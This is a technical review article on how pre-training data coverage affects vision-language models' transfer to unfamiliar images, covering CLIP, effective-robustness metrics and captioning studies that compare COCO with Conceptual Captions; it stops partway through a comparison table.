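# Pre-training data coverage and how well vision-language models transfer to unfamiliar images

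## What the coverage explanation claims and how transfer is measured

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images together with text. Depending on its training, it can match pictures with captions, describe a picture in words or answer questions about it. From 2021 onwards, some of these models recognised objects in sketches, paintings and photographs of objects in awkward poses far more reliably than earlier image classifiers, which had learned from photographs with one label each. The coverage explanation is that the training data already included many such images, so the tests were less unfamiliar than they looked. Other explanations are the models' design, their training method or the captions. If coverage is the main cause, a model will do badly on kinds of images missing from its training data, even if it scores well on the usual tests.

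### How the models learn

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the name of both a training method and the models OpenAI trained with it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for a caption, and training adjusts both encoders so that matching pictures and captions get similar lists.

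Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N image-text pairs allows N × N pairings, of which N are real and the other N² − N are mismatches. The contrastive loss pulls the real pairs together and pushes the mismatches apart. Write v_i for the encoding of image i, u_j for the encoding of caption j, and τ for a scaling factor that the model also learns. The image half of the loss is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

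The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption among all N in the batch. A second term uses the probability of the right image for each caption, and the full loss averages the two terms. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

Radford and colleagues started with a captioning model, which produces text word by word, but dropped it because it learned too slowly. It took three times as long to learn ImageNet's object classes as a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching that simpler model to the contrastive objective made it a further four times as efficient.

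Newer systems usually connect an image encoder, such as CLIP's, to a large language model, then train the combination on large sets of instructions about images (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*). The combined model can hold a conversation about a picture. Such models have been tested less on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit that compares CLIP-style models with BLIP2, a combined model, describes robustness beyond image classification as underexplored. Findings about CLIP should partly apply to combined models that reuse its encoder, but the language model and the later training add other data.

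All three kinds begin with pre-training on a large, general collection of data. Fine-tuning is further training on data for one task, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a university textbook, describes pre-training followed by fine-tuning as common practice. Zero-shot testing skips the fine-tuning. To classify a photograph with CLIP, one writes a sentence for each candidate class ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat"), encodes all the sentences, and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes that had long been the field's standard. This matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network that had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

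In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually meant recognising categories of object that were missing from training. Radford and colleagues used it more broadly, to mean testing a model on datasets it had not trained on. Zero-shot CLIP may therefore have learned from many thousands of captioned images of dogs, even though it did not train on ImageNet's labelled ones.

OpenAI built CLIP's training set by gathering 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, it looked for text that contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. The collection is proprietary, so researchers who want to inspect or alter the training data use public ones. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes one of the largest, with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. LAION (2023), the non-profit organisation behind it, explains that its datasets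 consist of links drawn from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, and contain no images. LAION (2024) later replaced the dataset with Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out the known links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Most experiments in this field use LAION-400M, an older and smaller release. These collections are a convenient substitute for OpenAI's data, but they are not fully independent of it because LAION used a CLIP model to filter them.

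The other common source is Flickr, the photo-sharing site. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that users uploaded there between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. Many have a camera-generated file name as their title. Radford and colleagues kept only the photographs with a natural-language title or description in English, a subset of about 15 million known as YFCC-15M.

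### What the explanation says

The coverage idea dates back to CLIP. In discussing the model's limitations, Radford and colleagues described the approach as a hope that with such a large and varied training set "all data will be effectively in-distribution", meaning that any test image would resemble something in training. They called this assumption naive and gave MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, as a counterexample. CLIP is good at reading digitally rendered text, which is common on the web, but its accuracy on MNIST was only 88%, lower than that of a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no images like MNIST's.

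One failure on digits is weak evidence by itself, but the older classifiers' training data fit the same pattern, because they contain few drawings or paintings. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings, paintings and cartoons. They set it strictly, so that about 98% of the labels it assigned were correct. By that count, renditions make up at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images and at least 7.9% of a version of LAION-400M with near-duplicates removed. The gap in absolute numbers is even wider because LAION is so much larger, with roughly 16 million renditions to ImageNet's 5,000.

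The coverage explanation predicts what happens when the training data change and everything else stays the same. If a CLIP model does well on sketches, replacing the sketches in its data with photographs should remove most of its advantage on sketches, provided the architecture, training objective, number of training pairs and caption style don't change. Adding sketches to the data of a model that lacked them should likewise produce most of that advantage. The explanation attributes most of the advantage to coverage, so if a model kept half of it after the sketches were replaced, other causes could also be involved.

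The looser claim that "the data" explain CLIP's performance is often given the same name. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that this claim could be true in two ways. Varied photographs might teach a model a better general notion of what a dog looks like, which it can then apply to drawings it has never seen. Or the model may have trained on many drawings of dogs. Only the second is coverage of the test content, and an experiment that only swaps one dataset for another cannot distinguish the two.

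Even in the narrow sense, "coverage" can refer to several properties of a dataset. Suppose the test is to recognise sketches of dogs.

- The number of images is the crudest property. A billion photographs of cars would not help much.
- The range of objects settles whether dogs occur at all.
- The range of image domains settles whether sketches occur at all. A domain, in the definition of Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, is a group of images that share a style.
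- The range of places matters less for dogs than for houses, kitchens or wedding clothes, which look different from one country to another.
- Examples per concept, or concept frequency, is the number of training pairs in which dogs appear. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) relates this count to accuracy, and reports that each equal step up in accuracy takes a multiplication of the examples.
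- Combinations are the most specific: whether the data include dogs drawn as sketches, rather than photographed dogs and sketched cats.

The last item leads to two tests of how far a model can generalise beyond its training data. Kempf and colleagues use the term compositional generalisation for a model recognising a sketched dog after training on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats. In domain generalisation, the model must recognise the sketched dog without having trained on any sketches.

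A training set may contain near-copies of the test images, or just many other images in the same style. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) dealt with the near-copies by removing the LAION images closest to each test set. This left most of the domain in place. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their style classifier over the pruned collection, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of it.

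### The rival explanations

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five differences between CLIP and older classifiers that could explain CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of the images, learning from language, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Later work has mostly followed this list. The paper's experiments supported the image distribution as the explanation. Architecture is another possible explanation, since the most accurate CLIP models use a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks that dominated ImageNet.

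The most intuitive alternative explanation is that vision-language models transfer well because they learn from language. A caption can mention a dog's pose, setting and colour as well as its breed, and a model that learns from all this might form a richer idea of the animal than one that learns from the bare label. Fang and colleagues give language an indirect role instead. Web images already come with captions, so nobody has to label them, which makes it practical to build a huge and varied training set. On their account, the models transfer well because of the coverage this training set provides.

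Caption quality is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. In their literature review, Kempf and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which richer captions made CLIP more robust. They also cite researchers who credit the contrastive loss with helping models recognise new pairings of attributes and objects. These findings don't contradict the coverage explanation outright, because several causes can operate at once, but they make it hard to interpret a comparison between two corpora with different captions.

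### The test sets

The same few image collections recur throughout this literature. All but DomainNet take their classes wholly or partly from ImageNet.

- ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's own collection process as closely as its makers could manage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell all the same, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
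- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, introduced, consists of sketch-like images and matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Object detectors lost 40–45% of their performance on it, according to *ObjectNet*.
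- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 real images that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, as *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains.
- DomainNet, from *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), has about 600,000 images in 345 categories and six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches.

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and most of DomainNet change the style of the image, so it is fairly clear what a training set would have to contain to cover them. It is less clear for ImageNetV2, which has the same classes and the same kind of photograph as ImageNet. If CLIP has an advantage there, a missing domain cannot explain it.

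The style labels are also imprecise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and several DomainNet sets belong to the opposite domain, such as photographs among the renditions. These photographs inflate the score of a model that can recognize objects only in photographs.

*AspectCLIP* (2026), which proposes a change to CLIP's training, still reports results on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. But these test sets cover a small part of the inputs a deployed model may receive. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, says that models with strong scores on ordinary benchmarks can do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. It adds that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of their questions systematically.

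### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses an example to show why raw accuracy misleads. One model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops 14 points while the first model's drops only 5. The second model may lead on the shifted set only because it is a better classifier in general. Comparing the drops alone would also mislead, since a model that guesses at random has no drop under any shift.

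Their solution was to ask how a model performs relative to what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They called the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

Here f is the model under study, and β gives the accuracy expected on the shifted set for a given accuracy on the standard set. To obtain β, Taori and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy for 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. They converted both accuracies to the logit scale, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the range near 0% and 100%, and fitted a line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and close for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). A model on the line has zero effective robustness, while one above it does better under the shift than its standard accuracy predicts.

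According to Fang and colleagues, most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. A CLIP model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore reach about 69% on ImageNetV2. A typical ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would reach about 63%, so β(0.75) = 0.63. CLIP's effective robustness is then 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06, or 6 points. This example is simplified because it treats the 12-point loss as fixed, whereas on the real baseline the loss shrinks as models get more accurate.

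Results on this measure weaken two of the rival explanations, architecture and dataset size. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found that changing the architecture added little robustness beyond what the gain in standard accuracy predicted. Training on a random fraction of the same dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the baseline, which is why Fang and colleagues ruled out size before running any experiments of their own. A large dataset also does not guarantee a gain in effective robustness. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, scored −0.23 points on the dataset shifts that Taori and colleagues tested.

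Effective robustness can be a misleading measure. Fang and colleagues found that some badly chosen text prompts raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only because they severely reduced its accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Taori and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed also measuring relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that an intervention produces. A useful intervention should raise both effective and relative robustness.

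Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's image encodings using ImageNet's labelled training pictures, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy over seven shifted test sets fell slightly, with a loss of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. Almost all of the effective robustness disappeared, even though the pre-training data, and hence the coverage, had not changed. Most of that change came from the baseline, because a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet is expected to score higher on the shifted test sets than a model with 76%. Pre-training coverage therefore cannot be the only thing that determines ρ, and figures for zero-shot and adapted models need to be kept separate.

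The most serious objection concerns the choice of standard test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. Shi and colleagues therefore used accuracy on both standard tests together to predict accuracy under distribution shift. Average effective robustness then fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for the YFCC models, and from 5.96 to zero for models trained on a LAION subset.

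This counts against the idea that CLIP training makes models robust in general. If anything, it favors the coverage explanation, because it suggests that these models differ from others because of their training data. But LAION holds many renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably contains some, and controlling for accuracy on that set may remove part of the effect in question. Shi and colleagues caution that sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may differ less from the training data of web-trained models than from that of ImageNet classifiers. The figures from Radford and colleagues and from Fang and colleagues use ImageNet as the only standard, and they show an advantage over ImageNet-trained models in particular.

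### Designs for testing the explanation

The ideal experiment would vary coverage and nothing else, at the scale of the web. Actual studies settle for less, in different ways.

| Design | Example | What it can isolate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same model on two existing corpora | Conceptual Captions against COCO Captions | The combined effect of switching corpus | Whether image range, size or caption style made the difference |
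| Keep the images, change the training method | Fang and colleagues | Language supervision and the contrastive loss | Which property of the images matters |
| Remove near-copies of test images | *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* | Close overlap with the test set | The effect of other images in the same style |
| Remove a whole image domain | Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Exposure to renditions | Objects and captions that leave along with the style |
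| Add or mix domains at similar dataset size | Kempf and colleagues | Variety of domains, and combinations of domain and object | Whether the result holds at web scale |
| Count concepts in the data of finished models | *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* | The relation between frequency and accuracy across many concepts | Cause and effect, since rare concepts may also be harder |
| Add images from more countries | Studies of geographic coverage | Whether gaps between regions shrink | Place as against language and captions, unless these stay fixed |

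## Conceptual Captions against COCO Captions

The oldest evidence about coverage comes from studies that trained the same model on two existing datasets. Between 2018 and 2021 the usual pair was COCO Captions, which is small and has captions carefully written by people, and Conceptual Captions, which has nearly thirty times as many images and comes from the web. Most of these studies used captioners, which are models that write a sentence about an image, and most of the models predate CLIP.

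### The corpora

COCO began as a dataset for object detection. It consists of Flickr photographs of everyday scenes, in which annotators marked every object belonging to one of 80 common categories. For COCO Captions, crowd workers wrote five sentences about each image, following instructions that kept the style fairly uniform. The 2017 training split has about 118,000 images. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) note in *nocaps* that captioning models trained on this data can typically describe dogs, people and umbrellas, but not accordions or dolphins.

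Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, built a much larger corpus without paying anyone to write captions. They used alt-text, the description that a web page's author can attach to an image for readers who cannot see it. Much alt-text is useless as a caption, so they put more than 5 billion images from about a billion English web pages through a series of filters:

1. The image filters kept JPEG files with both sides longer than 400 pixels and no extreme proportions, and removed pornography. More than 65% of candidates failed.
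2. The text filters removed alt-text that did not read like a sentence, such as search-engine keywords. Text without a noun, a determiner or a preposition failed, as did text containing words that are very rare in Wikipedia. About 3% of candidates passed.
3. An image classifier with roughly 100,000 labels tagged each picture. If no word in the alt-text matched a tag, the pair was out, which removed about 60% of what remained.
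4. A rewriting step replaced names with general words and deleted dates and places. An alt-text about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville became "actors attend the premiere at festival".
5. A last filter kept a caption only if every type of thing it mentioned occurred more than 100 times in the collection. About 55% of captions passed.

The resulting dataset had 3.3 million images with one caption each, including product shots, cartoons and drawings as well as ordinary photographs. The fifth step affects coverage because it deliberately removes rare concepts. Sharma and colleagues wanted a captioner to be able to learn every concept in the corpus well, so they excluded those with too few images, such as a fruit with only 40 pictures.

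Other researchers soon used the corpus for pre-training, where such caution makes less sense. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) therefore loosened the filters. It kept the check that text and image match, but allowed longer alt-texts and ones without prepositions. It also stopped replacing names, except those of people, which it replaced with a placeholder to protect privacy. The resulting dataset, CC12M, has 12.4 million pairs, and the original corpus became known as CC3M.

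The word "mangosteen" appears in no CC3M captions and in 212 CC12M captions. "Sumo" rose from 1 to 661 and "jellyfish" from 456 to 2,901. CC12M is less than four times the size of CC3M, so size alone cannot account for these increases. Changpinyo and colleagues also list some less informative increases, such as "Zanzibar" (0 to 1,138) and "Chevrolet" (1 to 12,181). The CC3M pipeline deleted place names and replaced brand names, so CC3M may well contain pictures of Chevrolets whose captions just call them cars. A count of caption words measures what a model can learn to name, but it can understate what is in the images.

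The looser filters almost certainly let in worse captions too. For CC3M, at least two of three raters judged 90.3% of about 4,000 sampled captions good. The figure for CC12M was 76.6%, based on two annotators who scored 100 captions from 1 to 5, with 4 or higher counting as good. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two scales differ and the CC12M figure has a sampling error of about 4 points either way.

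| | COCO Captions | CC3M | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | About 118,000 | 3.3 million | 12.4 million |
| Captions per image | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Origin of the captions | Crowd workers | Alt-text, strictly filtered, names replaced | Alt-text, loosely filtered, most names kept |
| Average caption length | About 10 words | About 10 words | About 20 words |
| Median number of captions that mention an object COCO covers poorly (394 such objects) | 37 | 462 | 3,110 |

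Replacing one of these corpora with the other changes every row of the table at once. The corpora differ in the number and type of their images, and their caption writers had different purposes. Any effect of coverage has to be separated from the effects of these other differences.

### Human raters and automatic scores disagree

Sharma and colleagues trained two captioning architectures, a Transformer and an older recurrent network, on COCO and on Conceptual Captions separately, then tested the models on 1,000 photographs from a third dataset, Flickr30K. Professional raters marked each caption good or bad without knowing which model had written it. With the Transformer, most raters marked a caption good 50.6% of the time when the model was trained on Conceptual Captions and 36.2% when it was trained on COCO. With the recurrent network, the rates were 41.8% and 27.6%. Training on Conceptual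 Captions instead of COCO raised the rate by about 14 percentage points, and using the Transformer instead of the recurrent network raised it by about 9.

Judging from the captions, the gap may have two causes. The first is vocabulary. Shown a covered walkway, the Conceptual-trained Transformer wrote "the cloister of the cathedral", while the COCO-trained one described a narrow hallway with two doors and a clock, though there was no clock. Sharma and colleagues suspect that COCO's scenes are too repetitive. If pictures of children at tables usually include cake, a captioner learns to mention cake. The second cause is the type of image. COCO contains only natural photographs, and the COCO-trained Transformer described a cartoon businessman as a fish on the side of a car. However, the cartoon came from the Conceptual Captions data, which favored the model trained on that dataset.

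On the same Flickr photographs, automatic scores reversed the ranking. The main one was CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh proposed in 2015 and which most of the results below also use. It compares a machine's caption c with several human captions s₁ to s_m of the same image:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\lVert g_n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g_n(s_j)\rVert}$$

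For each phrase of n words, g_n records how often it occurs in the caption, multiplied by a weight that is larger for phrases that are rarer across the test set. "Accordion" therefore counts for much more than "a man". The fraction is 1 if two captions use the same phrases in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The common variant also penalises differences in length, and papers scale the result up, so published scores can exceed 100.

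The COCO-trained Transformer had a CIDEr score of 35.9 on the Flickr photographs, and the Conceptual-trained one scored 22.7. Sharma and colleagues attribute this gap to the metric, which they say penalizes invented objects too lightly. Caption style probably also contributes, because crowd workers wrote the captions in both COCO and Flickr30K, so a model trained on COCO learns to write the kind of sentence that CIDEr rewards on Flickr30K. The same models' scores on COCO itself are consistent with this, at 103.2 after training on COCO and 34.5 after training on Conceptual Captions.

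A CIDEr comparison is therefore fair only if every model has learned the style of the test captions. Later studies met this condition by pre-training on web data and then fine-tuning every model on COCO.

### Objects that COCO lacks

Agrawal and colleagues built the nocaps benchmark ("novel object captioning at scale") to test captioning models on objects missing from COCO. It has 15,100 images from Open Images, an object-detection dataset with 600 classes, and eleven human captions per image. Ten captions serve as references, and the eleventh is scored against them as a human baseline. In a pilot, caption writers described a red panda as a brown rodent, so the final version showed them a list of the objects in each image.

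To sort the images, Agrawal and colleagues first matched COCO's 80 categories to Open Images classes. They then added 39 classes, such as tables and trees, that COCO's captions mention over 1,000 times. In-domain images contain only objects from these 119 classes, out-of-domain images contain only objects from the benchmark's other 394 classes, and near-domain images contain both.

The objects in nocaps are novel only relative to COCO. The original rules allowed captioned images only from COCO, though they permitted object detectors and plain text, and a separate leaderboard accepted systems that used extra data. Many of the "novel" objects are familiar to a captioner pre-trained on CC12M, so for such a model nocaps is a poor test of generalisation to unseen objects but a good way to measure how much pre-training coverage helps.

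Changpinyo and colleagues varied the pre-training corpus and kept the architecture, training objective and fine-tuning procedure the same. In *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2021) did the same with a stronger captioner, LEMON, and a new collection of about 200 million image and alt-text pairs. The table gives CIDEr scores for the base size of LEMON on the nocaps validation images after fine-tuning on COCO.

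| Captioner | Pre-training data | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changpinyo and colleagues | None | 72.8 | 57.1 | 34.1 |
| | CC3M | 81.8 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| | CC12M | 88.3 | 86.0 | 91.3 |
| LEMON, Hu and colleagues | None | 91.4 | 81.4 | 62.6 |
| | CC3M | 96.0 | 91.7 | 88.1 |
| | CC12M | 104.5 | 100.7 | 96.7 |
| | 200 million pairs | 107.7 | 106.2 | 107.9 |
| Human captions | | 84.4 | 85.0 | 95.7 |

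In the first group, pre-training on CC3M raised the in-domain score by 9.0 points and the out-of-domain score by 31.2, while CC12M raised them by 15.5 and 57.2. The score on COCO's own validation images hardly changed, at 108.5 without pre-training and 108.1 with CC12M, though doubling the fine-tuning steps brought the second figure to 110.9. In terms of effective robustness, accuracy on the standard test was nearly constant while accuracy on the shifted test nearly tripled. If web captions had simply made the captioner better overall, the COCO score should have risen too.

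The results before fine-tuning are consistent with this. A captioner trained only on CC12M scored 20.7 in-domain, far below the baseline's 72.8. Out-of-domain it scored 41.6, above the baseline's 34.1, even though its captions were in the wrong style for the test. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned about objects from pre-training and how to describe them from COCO.

LEMON shows a similar but less clear pattern. Pre-training on the 200 million pairs added 16.3 points in-domain and 45.3 out-of-domain. But LEMON also scored 133.3 on COCO, compared with 119.9 for an equivalent captioner without pre-training. At this scale, then, some of the benefit is general skill, and only the extra gain on unfamiliar objects is evidence for coverage. That extra gain is still large, since the out-of-domain improvement is nearly three times the in-domain one.

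### Coverage or sheer size

All the larger corpora in the table also cover more objects, so size is the obvious confounder. Hu and colleagues credit size. When they cut their collection to 12 million pairs, its scores differed from CC12M's by only 0.1 to 0.3 CIDEr points, so neither collection is better than the other, pair for pair. But both are broad samples of the web's alt-text and probably contain similar objects, so the comparison can't show whether 12 million pairs about a narrow range of objects would have done as well.

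In a more informative check, Changpinyo and colleagues found that a random quarter of CC12M, about 3.1 million pairs, gave roughly the same results on nocaps as all of CC3M. By the counts given above, the typical poorly covered object should appear in about 780 captions in such a quarter, against 462 in CC3M. If coverage alone determined the results, the quarter should have done somewhat better. Its noisier captions may have cancelled the advantage, or the advantage may have been too small to notice. Either way, most of CC12M's lead came from having more pairs, and the looser filters helped mainly by making those extra pairs available.

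Over a wider range, the gains do increase with the number of captions that mention an object. The typical out-of-domain object appears in 37 captions in COCO, 462 in CC3M and 3,110 in CC12M, and each doubling is associated with a gain of about nine CIDEr points. Three corpora are too few to establish a rule, but later work on concept frequency has tested the relation across thousands of concepts.

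Coverage in this setting also requires captions that name the objects in the images. Localized Narratives is a set of transcribed spoken descriptions of images. Part of it describes pictures from Open Images, which is also the source of the nocaps images. If only the images mattered, pre-training on that part should be ideal. It raised the out-of-domain score from 34.1 to 48.9, compared with 65.3 for CC3M. Changpinyo and colleagues point out that the narratives are long and tend to use generic words, such as "instrument" where a nocaps caption has "guitar".

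### Seeing new objects or naming them

None of these captioners learned to see from captions alone. The one that Changpinyo and colleagues used received its images in processed form, from three systems that had already learned from other data:

- Graph-RISE, a Google model that describes an image as a list of numbers, had learned to tell apart some 40 million very specific labels.
- An object detector had trained on Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed annotations of objects and regions. The network inside it had first trained on Google's JFT images and then on ImageNet.
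- Google's commercial image-labelling service supplied up to 16 tags per image, which the captioner read as text.

The captioner with no caption pre-training had all of this too, but still scored only 34.1 out-of-domain. For many test images, the tags probably included the word it needed, but it lacked training in putting such words into sentences because COCO's captions rarely use them.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues supports this reading. They paired a captioner trained only on COCO with an Open Images object detector, and used a decoding method called constrained beam search to force the names of detected objects into the caption. Without any new captions, the out-of-domain score rose from 31.3 to 66.4, about as high as the other captioner scored after CC3M pre-training. Forcing words in also lowered the COCO score from 116.2 to 97.7. Still, the experiment shows that a captioner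 can gain over 30 points out of domain when a separate detector recognises the objects.

The captioner may even have learned from this data to copy its tags. CC3M and CC12M contain only pairs in which some word of the alt-text matches a label from Google's image classifiers, and the captioner received labels from the same service, so during pre-training it could often predict part of the caption by repeating a tag. Copying tags would also raise scores on nocaps, where the human writers were given a list of object names. Repeating the experiment without the tags would show how much of the 57-point gain comes from copying.

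Recognition still accounts for part of the result. Agrawal and colleagues found that COCO's occasional mentions of a rare object were enough to teach a captioner how to use the word, but not what the object looks like. When they replaced the detector's predictions with the true object labels in their best system, the out-of-domain score rose again, from 71.7 to 86.7. LEMON's examples include errors of both vocabulary and recognition. Without pre-training, LEMON described a tuba as a large metal instrument, which is correct but doesn't name the object, and it misidentified a killer whale as a cat with a red tail.

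Comparing the two captioners gives an idea of how much the visual systems matter. After pre-training on the same CC3M pairs, LEMON scored 88.1 out-of-domain, while the captioner of Changpinyo and colleagues scored 65.3. LEMON uses a different detector, architecture and training recipe, and together these differences raised the score by almost as much as moving from CC3M to CC12M. The captioning results are good evidence that models need to have seen an object's name in captions, but weaker evidence that models learn to recognise new kinds of image from a corpus. CLIP is better suited to testing the second claim because it learns from pixels, without a detector or tags.

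### Tasks where COCO works better

Singh, Goswami and Parikh (2020), in *Are we pretraining it right?*, challenged the habit of choosing Conceptual Captions for its size. They pre-trained VisualBERT and ViLBERT to fill in missing words in text about an image, using COCO Captions, a sample of Conceptual Captions with the same number of pairs, or VQA 2.0, a set of questions and answers about COCO images. They then fine-tuned the models on several tasks.

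On VQA 2.0, where the model answers questions about pictures, VisualBERT reached 68.28% without pre-training. Pre-training on the Conceptual Captions sample raised this by 0.30 points to 68.58%, and pre-training on COCO raised it by 1.62 points to 69.90%. The gap between the two datasets is modest but larger than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, which Singh and colleagues measured at under 0.2 points. Using all of Conceptual Captions, about ten times as many pairs as the sample, did not close the gap.

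The coverage explanation predicts this result. The questions in VQA 2.0 are about COCO images, so COCO covers the test almost perfectly, and adding images of objects not found in COCO would not help. Caption quality is an alternative explanation, which Singh and colleagues tested by training a captioner on COCO, using it to write new captions for the Conceptual Captions images, and pre-training on those. Both models scored higher on VQA 2.0 with the new captions than with the original alt-text. The images were the same, so the captions must account for the improvement.

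The new captions probably also had a smaller vocabulary, because a captioner trained on COCO learns few words for things that COCO lacks. Accuracy improved anyway, since the test covers scenes like COCO's in plain language. The rewritten corpus still did worse than COCO, which could be due to the images or to mistakes in the machine-written captions. Experiments that hold the images fixed further separate the effects of images and captions.

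One task, MM-IMDB, resembled none of the corpora. It involves predicting a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary. VisualBERT did best with no image-text pre-training, scoring 68.14 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It scored 67.04 after pre-training on Conceptual Captions and 66.47 after COCO. Conceptual Captions, the broader corpus, lowered the score less, but its breadth did not extend to film posters with plot summaries, at least not in a sample of this size. ViLBERT scored almost the same after Conceptual Captions (66.70) as with no image-text pre-training (66.77).

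*UNITER* (Chen, Li et al., 2019) compared sources on a larger scale. One version of the model was pre-trained on COCO and Visual Genome, which share many images, and another on Conceptual Captions and SBU Captions, a set of captioned photographs from the web. The first two sources have 5.6 million texts for some 200,000 images, and the other two have 4 million texts for 4 million images. The five test scores summed to 400.93 for the first version, 396.91 for the second, and 405.24 for a third pre-trained on all four sources. A model pre-trained only on text reached 346.24, so image-text pre-training raised the total by at least 50 points, while the choice of source changed it by about 4.

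### Asking what the test requires

*Understanding Guided Image Captioning Performance across Domains* (Ng, Pang and colleagues, 2020) reports both outcomes on a single set of images. The researchers gave two models a picture and a guiding word, such as "cake", and asked for a caption about that part of the picture. One model was trained on Conceptual Captions, which has 3.3 million captions, and the other on Visual Genome, which has 3.6 million captions but only 107,000 images.

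All the test images came from Open Images. Half of the guiding words came from an object detector trained on Visual Genome, so they were familiar to the Visual Genome model by design. The others came from Google's image-labelling service and included concepts such as "love" and "adventure". Human raters scored the captions from 0 to 1 on how informative, correct and fluent they were. With the familiar words, the Visual Genome model averaged 0.84 and the Conceptual Captions model 0.75. With the less familiar words, the Conceptual Captions model scored higher, averaging 0.73 against the Visual Genome model's 0.66.

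Since the images were the same both times, unfamiliar images cannot explain the reversal. The share of guiding words that occurred in training cannot explain it either, because it was similar for the two models, at 67% of the distinct Google labels for Conceptual Captions and 62% for Visual Genome. Ng and colleagues suggest that the balance among guiding words matters. Visual Genome has more distinct guiding words, but a few of them dominate. Its guiding words have an entropy of 9.7 bits, equivalent to about 830 equally common words, compared with 10.6 bits, or about 1,550 equally common words, for Conceptual Captions. This is plausible, but Conceptual Captions also has about 30 times as many images, and the study did not separate the effect of balance from that of the number of images.

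How close each corpus is to the test data could reconcile all these findings. The next table uses the source of the images as a measure of closeness. It omits nocaps, where every model trained on COCO.

| Test | Test images | Corpus with the closer images | Corpus that gave the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQA 2.0), Singh and colleagues | COCO | COCO | COCO, by 1.32 points |
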